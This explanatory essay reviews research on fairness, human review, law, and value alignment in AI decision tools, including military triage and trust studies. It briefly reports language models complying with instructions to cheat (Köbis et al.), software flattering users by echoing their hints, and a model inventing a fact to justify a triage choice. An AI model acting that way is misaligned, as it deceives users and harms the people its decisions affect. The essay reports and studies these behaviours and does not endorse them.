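These participants may have been right about the procedure. One model did use gendered words, and someone can reasonably call that unfair whatever the results. Their only mistake would be to infer that the other model's recommendations were fairer, since both models made identical recommendations. The experiment leaves out much of procedural fairness, because the participants were judging strangers and nobody was seeking a reason for a decision or a chance to appeal it.

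Highlighting can also hide unfairness that works through a proxy, a neutral-looking feature that stands in for a protected one, like the employment gaps in the Workday case. *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023) reports that explanations helped people detect direct bias but not bias through proxies. People recognised proxy bias more easily when they were told how the proxy was connected to the protected feature. If the Dutch authority had removed nationality from its model but kept low income, the model might have looked much fairer to a reviewer while still treating parents almost as unfairly.

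### An assistant that admits it may be biased

A system could warn people about bias they cannot easily see. Mehrotra, Centeio Jorge and colleagues (2024), in *Integrity-based Explanations for Fostering Appropriate Trust in AI Agents*, tested this with 160 people, who estimated the calories in photographs of food with the help of an AI assistant. In each of 15 rounds, participants said whether they trusted themselves or the assistant more, then chose whose answer to use. The researchers counted trust as appropriate when a person trusted whichever was better at the task and also chose that one's answer.

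Each of the four groups had 40 people. The first group saw basic explanations. For the others, the assistant stressed its honesty about its uncertainty, described how it reached its answer, or pointed out possible biases in its data and model. Trust was appropriate in 55 percent of rounds in the group told about possible biases, compared with 41 to 43 percent in the other groups.

This improvement is smaller than it looks. Participants often said they trusted one party and then chose the other, sometimes with a good result. If those lucky rounds are counted, choices turned out well in 77 percent of rounds with the disclosure and 74.5 percent with the basic explanations. The disclosure mainly made what participants said more consistent with what they did. Mehrotra and colleagues found that it helped by increasing trust in the assistant, not by making participants more suspicious of it.

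People trusted the assistant that talked about honesty more than the one with basic explanations, rating their trust about 8 points higher, but their trust was appropriate barely more often. One participant trusted the assistant partly because it talked so much about being honest.

The admission of bias was somewhat more technical than the other explanations, which may have made people think harder. The calorie estimates also did not affect anyone's job or income, so the experiment cannot show how a benefits claimant would react to learning that the software assessing her might be biased.

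### What people say they want

Gillespie and colleagues (2025), in *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries, and 46 percent said they were willing to trust AI systems. Most said they would be more willing with assurances such as human oversight, monitoring of a system's reliability and independent checks. These include protections that Robodebt's victims lacked. A survey can show that the promise of human oversight reassures people, but not whether the oversight works.

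*Who lets AI take over?* (Yankouskaya, Almourad and colleagues, 2026) analysed answers from 30,994 internet users in 35 countries about four possible roles for AI. People were most willing to accept an AI companion for everyday tasks, followed by a mental-health adviser and a teacher for their child, and least willing to let an AI doctor diagnose them. Women were less willing than men to accept AI in all four roles, with the largest gaps in medicine and education. The answers date from July and August 2023, so they describe attitudes to much weaker systems than today's.

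Trust in information found online was the strongest predictor of willingness in every role. Countries still differed by nearly 30 percentage points after Yankouskaya and colleagues adjusted for personal factors such as optimism and anxiety. The same AI doctor is presumably equally safe in every country, so the answers are a poor guide to which systems deserve trust.

### Whether a human in the loop makes a decision fair

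Many proposals for fair AI require a human in the loop, a person who checks or approves what the system does. Robodebt is good evidence for this idea. IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* quotes the royal commission's conclusion that "removing the human element" was a key factor in the harm. A caseworker who phoned the student in the example would soon have learned that she had worked for only half the year.

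The Dutch scandal is evidence against relying on human review. A civil servant reviewed the parents whom the model selected, but according to Amnesty International, the reviewer received no information about why the model had given those parents a high score. A reviewer in that position knows only that the model flagged a family as suspicious, and has no explanation to examine or reject.

Reviewers may also have little practical freedom to disagree. Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner (2026), in *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines*, argue that algorithmic recommendations gain authority from the way organisations work. For example, an office might require caseworkers to write a page of justification whenever they overrule the software, but nothing when they agree. Many would soon overrule it only in the most obvious cases, even without automation bias. If something went wrong, the office could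 blame the caseworker who approved the decision.

A reviewer can do much more if she knows the reasons for a recommendation, can speak to the person the decision is about, has time to study the evidence and is not penalized for disagreeing. Even then, she sees one case at a time. She could judge every Dutch family correctly without noticing that twice as many of her files came from parents of foreign descent. Someone also has to compare cases and have the power to change the rule that selects them.

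### What the law requires

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if these have legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. When an organisation relies on a contract or on consent, it must still let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. The GDPR also entitles people to meaningful information about the logic involved.

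The word "solely" limits this protection, because an organisation can try to avoid Article 22 by having an employee approve each result, as a civil servant did in the Dutch case. The EU's Court of Justice made this harder in 2023, when it ruled in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. Under the ruling, producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score when deciding whether to offer a contract. California's 2026 ban on AI-only firing decisions raises a similar problem, because a manager could sign a list of names without reading the files, adding very little to the software's decision.

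The EU's AI Act is more specific about human oversight. Its oversight requirements apply to systems it classes as high-risk, including many used in hiring and public benefits. Providers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay alert to automation bias, override their outputs and stop them. Organisations that use the systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The Act exempts systems used exclusively for military purposes, so it would not protect the medic's casualties.

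These duties do not apply yet. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law known as the Omnibus postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

In Australia, the Robodebt Royal Commission recommended a consistent legal framework for automated government decisions. Under this framework, people would have a clear path to review, departments would explain in plain language how their systems work, and independent experts could examine the rules and algorithms. The commission also recommended a body to monitor and audit automated decisions. UTS's *Reflections on Government Robodebt Royal Commission response* reports that the government accepted both proposals.

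Carney argues in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* that the reforms protect individual rights better but do little about the more powerful structural causes of such failures. The history of Robodebt partly supports this criticism. People could already appeal, and tribunals had rejected income averaging, but the government kept using it. An auditing body could find such a fault without waiting for enough people to appeal, though it would need the power to make a department stop.

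## What it means for a system to share its user's values

Laws, audits and appeals can limit how a system treats people, but the system still has to make choices within those limits. Where experts disagree about the right choice, one proposal is to build a system that chooses as its user would. Value alignment is the degree to which a system's choices follow a given person's or group's values. Following a person's values can mean several things, which sometimes lead to different choices.

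### Instructions, preferences, values and norms

Suppose the medic typed "our own unit first" into her triage software before a mission. Four people are now wounded, and the software could rank any of them first, depending on what it follows.

| What the software follows | Whom it ranks first |
|---|---|
| Her instruction | A comrade with a broken leg, because he belongs to her unit |
| Her present preference | A driver behind a wall, because she is frightened and wants to stay under cover |
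| Her considered values | A civilian, because she has long believed that people who did not choose to fight should come first |
| A norm that binds everyone | An enemy soldier with a collapsed lung, because his need is the most urgent and the laws of war let only medical reasons decide the order of treatment |

The instruction is the easiest to check, since the medic can see whether the software did what she typed. But she typed it before she knew who would be hurt. Her present preference is more current, but it comes from fear, and she may be ashamed of it tomorrow. Her considered values are those she would stand by after calm thought, and value alignment usually aims at these. But the software can only infer them, and if it infers wrongly, it will disobey her to serve a value she does not hold. The norm applies whether or not she agrees with it, so software that obeys it shares her values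 only if she accepts the norm too.

### Agreement, reasons and flattery

Decision alignment means recommending the option that a person's values favour. Reason alignment means justifying a recommendation by values that the person holds. An example from Hu and colleagues shows how a system could achieve the first without the second. An ambulance crew has just loaded a wounded man when they learn that he is an armed robber and that the shop clerk he shot is in equally serious condition. The ambulance has room for only one patient. A language model set to value continuity of care, which means staying with current patients rather than switching to new ones, chose to transport the robber. Its justification cited continuity of care, but also included the claim that a crew should not judge a patient's worth by his actions. A paramedic who values continuity of care but also thinks that robbers deserve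 less would agree with the decision and reject part of the justification.

Agreement can also be flattery. If the medic types that she is inclined to treat her comrade first, and the software agrees, she cannot tell whether it shares her values or is repeating her view. She could find out by entering the same case twice with opposite hints. If the ranking changes with the hint, the software is flattering her. Software that follows her considered values will also sometimes contradict her, for instance when she is frightened.

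Flattery is especially harmful when it distorts factual estimates. Software can reflect the medic's loyalty by giving her comrade more weight, but it should not try to please her by inflating its estimate of his chances. If it did, she could no longer see what the other man loses because of her loyalty.

### Turning answers into a profile

DARPA's In the Moment programme tries to make values measurable. Two teams measure how people decide, two build systems that decide the same way, and another tests whether people will delegate to those systems (DARPA, *Developing Trustworthy AI to Inform Decisions When Every Moment Counts*, 2023).

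The researchers first choose decision attributes. Hu and colleagues used six, drawing on earlier research and interviews with triage experts. Besides fairness, risk aversion and continuing care, these were:

- Protocol focus: sticking to rules even when an exception seems sensible.
- Moral desert: favouring patients who behaved well or were not to blame for their injuries.
- Utilitarianism: seeking the best overall result for a group, even if some patients get less care.

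Later studies used other attributes. *Modeling Human Decision Attributes to Enhance AI Trustworthiness* (Cohn, Bixler and colleagues, 2025) measured how strongly people prioritise the number of lives saved and the quality of life survivors can expect. McVay and colleagues measured attributes including merit focus (which resembles moral desert), the weight a medic gives to her own safety, and her tendency to search for more casualties instead of staying with those she has found.

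The researchers then write dilemmas in which each option expresses a high or low level of an attribute. In one by Hu and colleagues, a medic and an inexperienced assistant have six casualties to treat. They can treat all six together, giving each a moderate chance of survival, or the medic can treat three herself, giving those three a high chance, and leave the other three to the assistant, giving them a low chance. Hu and colleagues label the second option risk-averse.

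An example with invented numbers can show why splitting the group is called risk-averse. If moderate, high and low chances of survival mean 50, 90 and 10 percent, both options save three people on average. But if the patients' chances are independent, the risk that fewer than two survive is about 11 percent when the two treat everyone together and only 2 percent when they split the group. Splitting the group makes the number of survivors more predictable, although the three patients left to the assistant will probably die.

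When Hu and colleagues set a model to high risk aversion, it split the group. Part of its justification was that treating everyone together would probably lower overall survival, but that information was not in the scenario. A medic who read this explanation might accept the choice as medically better, when it actually depended on her attitude to risk.

Next, people answer the dilemmas, and the researchers turn their answers into a profile. Cohn and colleagues represent each attribute as a distribution, which records how often a person's answers fall at each level, because two people with the same average can decide differently. For example, one medic might compromise in every dilemma, while another saves the most people in half of them and treats the worst injured in the rest. Software that copied one would be a poor match for the other.

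Finally, the system answers the same dilemmas, and an alignment score compares its answers with the person's. Cohn and colleagues use a measure called Jensen-Shannon divergence:

JSD = ½ Σ p log₂(p/m) + ½ Σ q log₂(q/m)

For each kind of answer, p is the share of the person's answers of that kind, q is the same share for the system, and m is the average of p and q. The divergence is 0 if the shares are identical and 1 if the person and the system never give the same kind of answer. Suppose a medic chooses the option that saves the most lives in 80 percent of dilemmas. The divergence is 0 for a system that also does so in 80 percent of dilemmas, 0.11 for one that always does so, and 0.28 for one that does so in 20 percent.

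The medic and the system can have a divergence of 0 and still disagree in every case. If the medic saves the most lives in half the dilemmas and the system does so only in the other half, their shares are identical. Cohn and colleagues use a later method that reduces this problem by taking into account which question produced each answer. They first have a larger group answer the questions to learn how people at each level of an attribute tend to respond, then use those patterns to estimate a new person's level.

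The profiles also depend on how many questions people will answer. Cohn and colleagues estimated that an accurate profile needs 30 to 50 questions per scenario, but one of their studies used about 12 per attribute and the next only six. McVay and colleagues report that people's scores predicted whom they treated and evacuated first in a less scripted virtual-reality exercise, which suggests that the scores capture more than how people answer questionnaires. However, participants in the exercise were not in real danger, so we cannot tell from it what a frightened medic would do.

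### Steering a language model towards a profile

Hu and colleagues steered models with prompts, the written instructions given with each case. For high moral desert, they instructed the model to favour patients who were hurt while helping others or were blameless. Because a model's answers vary between runs, they added a weighted vote. The model answers five times with the prompt for the target level and five times with the prompt for the opposite level. Each answer to the first prompt adds a point to the option chosen, and each answer to the second subtracts a point from the option chosen.

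Suppose a researcher prompts a model to give moral desert high weight in the ambulance case, a prompt that should favour the clerk. The model chooses the clerk twice and the robber three times. With the opposite prompt, it chooses the robber all five times. An ordinary vote on the first five answers would pick the robber. The weighted vote subtracts the answers given under the opposite prompt, so the clerk gets 2 − 0 = 2 points, the robber gets 3 − 5 = −2, and the clerk wins. The subtraction cancels the model's existing tendency to choose the robber and leaves the effect of the prompt.

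The table shows how often the answers of one model, Llama 2 13B, fit the target.

| Method | High targets | Low targets |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 49.4% | 50.6% |
| One prompt | 79.6% | 76.1% |
| Vote on five answers to the target prompt | 79.5% | 75.8% |
| Weighted vote on ten answers | 83.0% | 86.4% |

The improvement came from the opposite prompts, since voting on the target prompt alone did not help. But the method lowered Falcon 7B's accuracy on high targets, from 60.6 percent without steering to 46.5 percent with the weighted vote.

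These targets were also crude. Hu and colleagues chose the high and low levels themselves instead of measuring them in medics, and some of the low levels are vague. The prompt for low utilitarianism instructs the model to follow its feelings about patients or values such as kindness, fairness, respect or loyalty, which could each favour a different patient. A moderate target also has no obvious opposite. Mainali, Sureshbabu and colleagues (2025), in *Classical AI vs. LLMs for Decision-Maker Alignment in Health Insurance Choices*, adapted the weighted vote to three invented people with low, medium and high tolerance for risk. For each person, the researchers subtracted answers to the other two people's prompts. The language models did about as well as an older method that looks up similar past cases, which was slightly better for the person with medium tolerance.

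*ALIGN* (Ravichandran, Joy and colleagues, 2025) presents software for comparing such methods. Researchers can change the model, the prompt or the attribute and see the answers side by side. Prompts raised the accuracy of four newer models on the triage dilemmas of Hu and colleagues from about 50 percent to between 66 and 75 percent.

Ravichandran and colleagues also tried steering models to answer opinion surveys as people of a given region, education or income do, but this worked less well. Telling the largest model to answer as someone earning at least $100,000 lowered its accuracy for that group from 70.0 to 56.4 percent. If a model given such a label cannot reliably reproduce the group's typical answers, the label is a weak basis for predicting what one medic would do.

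ALIGN could steer a model by only one attribute at a time, but a medic has views about risk, rules and merit. Adams, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Steerable Pluralism*, handle several attributes together. The model scores every option on every attribute, guided by scored examples, and a simple formula then picks the option whose scores are closest to the user's profile.

In the ambulance case, taking the clerk might score 0.9 on moral desert and 0.1 on continuing care, while taking the robber scores 0.1 and 0.9. For a paramedic whose profile is 0.8 and 0.4, the clerk is closer, at a distance of √(0.1² + 0.3²) ≈ 0.32, compared with 0.86 for the robber. For a paramedic whose profile is 0.3 and 0.7, the robber is closer, at 0.28 compared with 0.85. The system uses the same scores for both paramedics, and either can inspect them to see why it chose as it did.

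This method did slightly better than prompting in tests by Adams and colleagues. On everyday moral questions, it found the answer closest to the target 58 to 59 percent of the time, compared with about 55 percent for prompting. The tests did not include triage. The formula also treats every attribute as equally important. According to Kitware's *Building AI That Humans Can Trust* (2026), the company's newer systems predict how relevant each attribute is to a case. McVay and colleagues report that tuned systems matched real participants' profiles on four attributes at once significantly better than an untuned system did.

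### The thief and the person who tried to stop him

Ravichandran and colleagues illustrate their software with a case in which a car has injured a thief and a person who tried to stop him. An untuned language model treats the thief first because his injuries are more serious. When they tune the same model to high moral desert, it treats the other person first because he has more "moral merit".

The tuned system works as its designers intended. A medic who believes in moral desert would probably prefer it, and in the programme's trials medics trusted a system more when its decisions were closer to their own. But the thief has a strong complaint, because he needs help more urgently and the medic has put him second as a kind of punishment. A court would not impose that punishment even if it convicted him of theft, and the medic has imposed it without a hearing, perhaps on the word of a bystander.

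Two of the six attributes, fairness and moral desert, can conflict. Fairness, as Hu and colleagues use the word, requires disregarding a patient's past actions, so putting the thief second because he stole is high on moral desert and low on fairness. A system therefore cannot be both fair in this sense and aligned with a user who believes in moral desert.

One defence of matching the user's values is that she would have made the same choice without the software, so it does the thief no additional harm. This is plausible if she decides every case herself, but less so if she delegates to the software, which may then apply her view to patients she never sees. She might also have relented when she saw how badly the thief was hurt.

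A better defence of matching the user's values is that no system is neutral. Treating the worst injured first is also a moral choice, and it can lead to more deaths if they are beyond help. A system has to apply somebody's values in such cases, and the medic at least knows the situation and has to answer for the result. This defence works well for risk aversion, or for whether to search for more casualties, because each patient could see a reason for either choice. It does not justify favouring the medic's own unit, because matching her values is good only when she may properly apply them to other people.

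### The limits developers build in

A developer's training may leave a system unable to match its user's values. In *Behavioural feasible set*, Park (2026) studies this problem in business. The behavioural feasible set is the range of recommendations a system can realistically produce after its developer has trained it towards values such as safety and honesty.

Park's model begins with p₀, the probability that a system recommends the cautious option when nobody pushes it either way. It assumes that added context can shift the system's probabilities only by a limited amount. Bringing the system to the point where it is equally likely to recommend either option requires a shift of at least

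½ ln(0.5/p₀) + ½ ln(0.5/(1 − p₀)).

This is 0.51 if p₀ is 90 percent and 1.61 if it is 99 percent, so a user has to push a system that is 99 percent certain about three times as far as one that is 90 percent certain.

Park tested this with 20 dilemmas. In one, contamination at a food factory is below the legal limit but rising, and the company can keep producing while it monitors the contamination or stop to find the source. Park first asked each model for a recommendation without pressure, then added that the company faced bankruptcy, demanding shareholders or strong competitors. The table shows how often the pressure reversed a model's preference for the cautious option.

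| Model | Reversals |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B before alignment training | 67% |
| Llama 3.1 8B after alignment training | 9% |
| GPT-5 mini | 25% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2% |

The two commercial models never reversed a recommendation about physical safety or honesty. They differed most on the welfare of third parties, where pressure changed GPT-5 mini's recommendation 78 percent of the time and Claude Haiku 4.5's 11 percent. A company that chooses between these models is therefore also choosing how easily pressure can change the advice it gets about outsiders' welfare.

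In a second experiment, Park had both versions of Llama rank five groups with a stake in a business decision. After training, Llama ranked shareholders first 28 percent of the time, down from 69 percent, and customers first 42 percent of the time, up from 8 percent. The rankings were about as lopsided as before, so training had replaced one set of priorities with another.

Park concludes that better prompts cannot solve the problem, but the evidence supports only a weaker claim, because the added pressure was brief and the prompts were deliberately simple. Pressure was also not always a good reason to change a recommendation. A threat of bankruptcy does not make contaminated food safer, so a system that still recommends stopping production may be giving good advice. Even so, triage software built on such a model might closely match a fair-minded medic but not one who favours her own unit.

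Experiments on dishonesty suggest why developers might want such limits. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Nature, 2025), Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues paid people according to the die rolls they reported, so people could earn more by lying. About 95 percent were honest when they reported the rolls themselves. Fewer than 20 percent were honest when they could instead give a machine a general goal, somewhere between accuracy and profit, which let them profit from a lie without telling it themselves or explicitly instructing the machine to lie.

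Köbis and colleagues also had people write instructions for human agents and language models. The models were far more likely than the humans to carry out instructions to cheat fully. Explicit warnings against cheating reduced this but usually did not eliminate it. A human assistant's conscience can restrain a dishonest employer, but the employer loses that restraint by delegating to a machine that does what he wants. The stakes were small and the victims were researchers, so people might behave differently if their lies could injure someone. Still, the experiments show that a system can behave worse when it follows its user's wishes more closely.

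### Whose values should govern

People dispute whose values AI systems should follow, as Park notes, citing the philosopher Iason Gabriel (2020). The case for following the user's values is strongest when the decision mainly affects her. Someone choosing health insurance for herself can reasonably expect software to respect her attitude to risk, even if experts would choose differently. A medic's own preferences carry less authority because she makes decisions about other people's lives.

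The people affected have the most to lose, and sometimes a system can follow their values directly. McVay and colleagues suggest that similar tools could help patients' advocates represent a patient's priorities in medical decisions. This is harder in triage, where casualties may be unconscious and each might want to be treated first. But soldiers could agree on rules before a mission, when none of them knows who will be wounded. Most would have reason to reject a rule that favours one unit, since any of them might be hurt near another unit's medic.

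A profession can offer training, experience and shared rules. Dstl hopes that the decision-making principles of an experienced medic could guide other practitioners and so speed up treatment. Software built on those principles would follow the experienced medic's values even when its user disagreed. This may well improve care, but medical skill does not make someone an authority on moral questions, such as whether a thief deserves to wait for treatment. Professionals can also share a prejudice, which software tuned to their values would reproduce.

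Developers are in the best position to prevent some abuses before a system reaches any user. But users and the people affected did not choose the developer's values and often cannot find out what they are. The public has a better claim to set limits, because laws apply to everyone and people can challenge them openly. Yet laws are often too general to determine which of two casualties should take priority, and a majority can be unfair to a minority.

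These claims conflict less if each group governs a different part of the decision. The law can forbid deciding on grounds such as unit membership, and the profession can set medical priorities within the law. Developers can enforce those limits and publish any of their own, while the people affected can help write the rules and complain when a system breaks them. The system would then follow the user's values on whatever remains, such as whether to save one life for certain or take a gamble that would save 1.1 on average.

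Some attributes are hard to place in this scheme. A medic who gives great weight to quality of life will favour patients likely to recover well. Some doctors would call this a reasonable use of scarce care, but a disabled soldier could object that it treats his life as worth less. Before anyone tunes a system to the medic's view, someone has to decide whether she is entitled to apply it.

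## Whether shared values make people trust a system

DARPA tunes software to a medic's values because it expects medics to hand more decisions to a system that decides as they would. Researchers have since tested versions of this prediction on military medics, students searching virtual buildings and people looking for advice about everyday dilemmas. Shared values often raised trust in these experiments, though not always by much. People are also poor at judging whether a system shares their values.

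### The trial with military medics

McVay and colleagues recruited 75 people from the Virginia Air National Guard and the US Army's 25th Infantry Division, most of them combat medics, and report results for 64. They profiled each participant, then showed them the decisions of several AI systems. These included one tuned to the available profile closest to the participant's own, one tuned to the most distant profile, and an untuned baseline. Participants rated how much they trusted each system.

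Trust rose with alignment, with a correlation of 0.22 when the systems differed on a single attribute, such as the weight given to a patient's unit (p = 0.002), and 0.23 when they differed on several attributes at once (p < 0.001). Correlations this large would be very unlikely if alignment and trust were unrelated.

Alignment also predicted delegation. When participants had to choose between the aligned system and the baseline, those willing to delegate chose the aligned one 85 percent of the time. Each one-unit rise in alignment multiplied the odds of choosing the aligned system by 2.75 (the odds ratio). With a one-unit rise, a medic who would otherwise choose it half the time would choose it 73 percent of the time, and one who would otherwise choose it three times out of four would choose it 89 percent of the time. The size of a unit depends on the scale of the alignment score, so the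 odds ratio is better evidence that alignment matters than of how much it matters.

### How much a correlation of 0.22 explains

Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one thing that goes along with variation in the other. Since 0.22² ≈ 0.05, alignment accounts for about 5 percent of the variation in the medics' trust ratings. The rest comes from other factors, such as how trusting a medic is, what she thinks of AI and how she uses a rating scale.

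If alignment and trust both follow a bell curve, then for two ratings picked at random, the system with the closer alignment will have the higher trust rating about 57 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance.

The two results are compatible, even though the 85 percent figure looks much more impressive. For example, a medic who trusts machines might give the aligned system 4.2 and the baseline 4.0, while a more suspicious medic gives them 2.2 and 2.0. Both would choose the aligned system, but alignment would account for only 1 percent of the variation in their four ratings. The rest would come from the difference between the two medics. The trial therefore suggests that alignment can determine which of two systems a medic prefers, even though it is a poor predictor of how much she will trust either.

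The 85 percent figure also calls for some caution. A medic facing a forced choice cannot refuse both systems and decide for herself. In their conference slides, McVay and colleagues attribute the figure to "delegators" without defining the term, so the figure may leave out the people who were least willing to hand over a decision. A medic who sees a system choose as she would have may also conclude that it is good at medicine, so part of the extra trust may come from perceived ability rather than shared values.

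### When a robot learns what someone cares about

Bhat, Lyons and colleagues (2024), in *Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*, asked when adapting a machine to a person's values helps. They began with a simulation in which a person searches a series of buildings for threats. At each building, a robot recommends either going straight in or sending an armoured vehicle first, which protects the person but takes time. The person and the robot can weigh health and time differently.

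In the simulation, meeting a threat without protection takes away 10 points of health, and using the vehicle takes away 10 points of time. Suppose a cautious searcher gives health a weight of 0.7 and time a weight of 0.3, while the robot weights them equally. The table shows the expected loss under each set of weights.

| | Threat 10% likely | Threat 90% likely |
|---|---|---|
| Searcher: going straight in | 0.7 | 6.3 |
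| Searcher: using the vehicle | 3 | 3 |
| Robot: going straight in | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| Robot: using the vehicle | 5 | 5 |

When the building is probably empty, the searcher and the robot both prefer to go straight in, so their different values don't affect the choice. When it is probably dangerous, the searcher wants to use the vehicle, but the robot still recommends going in without it. Accordingly, Bhat and colleagues found that mismatched values reduced trust in the robot a little in low-risk missions and a lot in high-risk ones.

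Sharing values did not always produce trust either. When the simulated person and the robot were both extremely cautious, trust was generally low. The robot recommended caution for its long-term benefits, but the person judged each recommendation by its immediate result. In a mission with few threats, using the vehicle usually wasted time. A cautious medic might lose patience with software that shares her caution and keeps asking for checks that find nothing.

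These results depend on how Bhat and colleagues programmed the simulated people. A simulated person gains trust whenever a recommendation turns out at least as well, by that person's own values, as the alternative would have. To test whether real people behave this way, the researchers had 24 University of Michigan students carry out three missions each. Every mission had 40 sites, 23 of which contained a threat, and the students rated their trust after each site. The robot dealt with the students' values differently from one mission to the next.

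| | Robot assumed the student shared its values | Robot learned the student's values but kept its own | Robot adopted the student's values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average trust, from 0 to 1 | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.65 |
| Sites where the student did as recommended | 28.2 | 28.7 | 35.6 |
| Team performance score | 45.9 | 49.1 | 51.6 |

Students trusted the robot no more when it only learned what they cared about. When it also adapted its recommendations, their trust rose sharply, and they felt less frustrated and thought they were performing better. But the differences in actual performance were not statistically significant. With only 24 students, the experiment could have missed a modest gain, but Bhat and colleagues suggest a simpler explanation, that students usually had enough information to decide for themselves and so made much the same choices whatever the robot recommended. The students seem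 to have trusted the adaptive robot largely because it recommended what they were going to do anyway.

The students were not necessarily wrong to trust the robot, since its advice did suit their priorities, but they gained little from it. A medic would gain more from a system that matches her priorities when she has no time to work out the answer herself, but that is also when she is least able to check the system's answer.

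Bhat and colleagues conclude that adapting to a person helps when the robot starts with a poor guess about that person's values. In the simulation, a robot that weighed health and time equally kept the trust of people who cared more about time, because its advice already suited them, but lost the trust of people who cared more about health. Adapting made a clear difference only for the people who cared more about health. If medics mostly agreed about how much risk to take, a system with one fixed setting might therefore be trusted nearly as much as one tuned to each medic. A fixed setting would match many medics' values poorly on questions that divide them, such as loyalty to their own unit.

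### Sharing reasons without sharing the decision

The robot in these missions could match a student's choices but gave no moral reasons for its advice. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* varies decision alignment and reason alignment separately to compare them. The researchers gave 121 people in the United States and Britain a questionnaire about their values, then showed them eight everyday dilemmas, each with replies from three AI advisers.

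In one dilemma, someone must choose between attending a close friend's birthday party and preparing for a work presentation. The table shows what the advisers recommended to a person who valued caring for others above achievement, and how often participants chose each kind of adviser across all eight dilemmas.

| Recommendation | Reason given | What matched the person's values | Share of choices |
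|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the party | Being there shows that you care about your friend | Decision and reason | 31% |
| Go to the party | Turning up shows competence and helps your reputation | Decision only | 29% |
| Stay home and prepare | Caring for a friend also means not overextending yourself | Reason only | 40% |

People most often wanted advice from the adviser that used their own values to argue for the opposite choice. One explanation is that they wanted to hear another side in terms they cared about. An adviser that supports someone's decision with the reasons they already had gives them little to think about.

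The result may also have a less interesting explanation. The researchers inferred each person's "decision" from the questionnaire, not from what she said she would do. Someone who generally puts friends first may still have wanted to stay at home that evening, in which case the adviser counted as disagreeing with her actually agreed. The preference also seemed stronger in dilemmas between concern for others and personal success, so it might be weaker with other dilemmas.

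The researchers then asked about new tasks, such as answering an apology, dividing a charitable donation and screening job candidates. For each task, participants could choose one of the advisers or refuse them all. They refused them all in 12 percent of cases when the adviser would only be consulted, 27 percent when it would draft a message for them to review, and 38 percent when it would act on their behalf. The 27 percent figure is harder to compare because the drafting tasks were different. But the same six tasks were used for consulting and acting, so differences between tasks cannot explain the rise from 12 to 38 percent. The rise also fits the earlier finding by Li and colleagues that people accept AI less when it carries out actions than when it gives advice.

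In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, participants who would let an adviser act for them chose each of the three advisers about a third of the time, so sharing the person's values made no detectable difference. In the study by McVay and colleagues, most of the medics who delegated preferred the aligned system. This may be because the medics were shown how each system decided cases like the ones at issue, while the participants in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* had to guess how an adviser they had seen discussing a birthday party would choose between job applicants.

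People who strongly preferred one of the competing values to the other were also more reluctant to use any adviser. Refusals to consult one rose from 5 percent in the third of participants with the weakest preferences to 17 percent in the third with the strongest, and refusals of a draft rose from 16 to 41 percent. Refusals to let the adviser act were high in all three groups. If this exploratory result holds up, the people who care most about having their values followed may be among the hardest to persuade to use a system by tuning it to those values.

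All of these tasks were hypothetical, so the percentages measure only what people say they would hand over to AI. A recruiter with 300 applications to read might delegate more readily than she would admit in a survey, and a medic who could lose a patient might delegate less.

### Moral advice from machines

People may also not trust a system that shares their values because they think machines should not make moral decisions. Bigman and Gray reported in 2018 that people are averse to machines making such decisions, seemingly because they think machines have no inner experience. If that is the objection, tuning the system to match people's values cannot remove it. A medic might accept that the software's priorities are exactly hers and still object that it feels nothing for the casualties.

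In *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian*, Myers and Everett (2025) studied advice rather than decisions, in four experiments with a total of 2,604 people. In one dilemma, people are hiding from enemy soldiers in a cellar, and someone has to decide whether to smother a crying baby so that the soldiers don't find them all. Participants gave their own view and then read a recommendation with a one-sentence justification. The wording was the same whether they believed it came from a human expert or an AI system.

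In experiments by Myers and Everett, people trusted an AI adviser less than a human one, were less willing to take its advice on other issues, and would blame someone more for following it. In the first two experiments, whether people agreed with the recommendation predicted their trust better than whether the adviser was human, which supports the idea that shared values build trust. But even people who had agreed with an AI adviser expected to agree with it less in future than those who had agreed with a human giving the same advice. Myers and Everett suggest that people regard good moral advice from a machine as something of a fluke.

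A medic who thinks this way won't be much reassured if the software matches her decision in one case, and she may need to see many matches before she is persuaded. She may also have firm ideas about the software's values before it recommends anything. Myers and Everett found that participants expected AI advisers to favour the greater good more than human advisers do. Participants also trusted any adviser less if it recommended killing one person to save several, even after the researchers adjusted for whether participants agreed with the recommendation.

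Other results seem to contradict this distrust. Dillion and colleagues (2025) found that people rated a language model's moral advice as more moral, thoughtful and correct than an expert's. *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026) cites that finding and reports experiments that help explain the conflict.

Researchers gave 189 people everyday dilemmas, such as whether to keep a promise to sell a laptop to an uncle for $200 after another buyer offered $300. A language model had written all the advice, but some participants were told that it came from a philosopher with a doctorate. People rated the supposed philosopher as more reliable and, when the advice was to be unselfish, as more trustworthy. Yet the advice shifted their judgments by about 13 points on a 100-point scale, with no significant difference between the two labels.

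In a second experiment, 490 people first asked a chatbot their own questions. The researchers had instructed it to give half of them useless advice, and it told one person with lazy teammates to try interpretive dance. These people thought little of the chatbot, but when it then gave them sensible-looking advice about a moral dilemma, they changed their answers about as much as people whose chatbot had been helpful all along. In a third experiment, good reasons made a recommendation no more persuasive than no reasons, although absurd reasons seemed to weaken it. Landes and colleagues conclude that people judge each reply separately and defer to it if it seems good enough.

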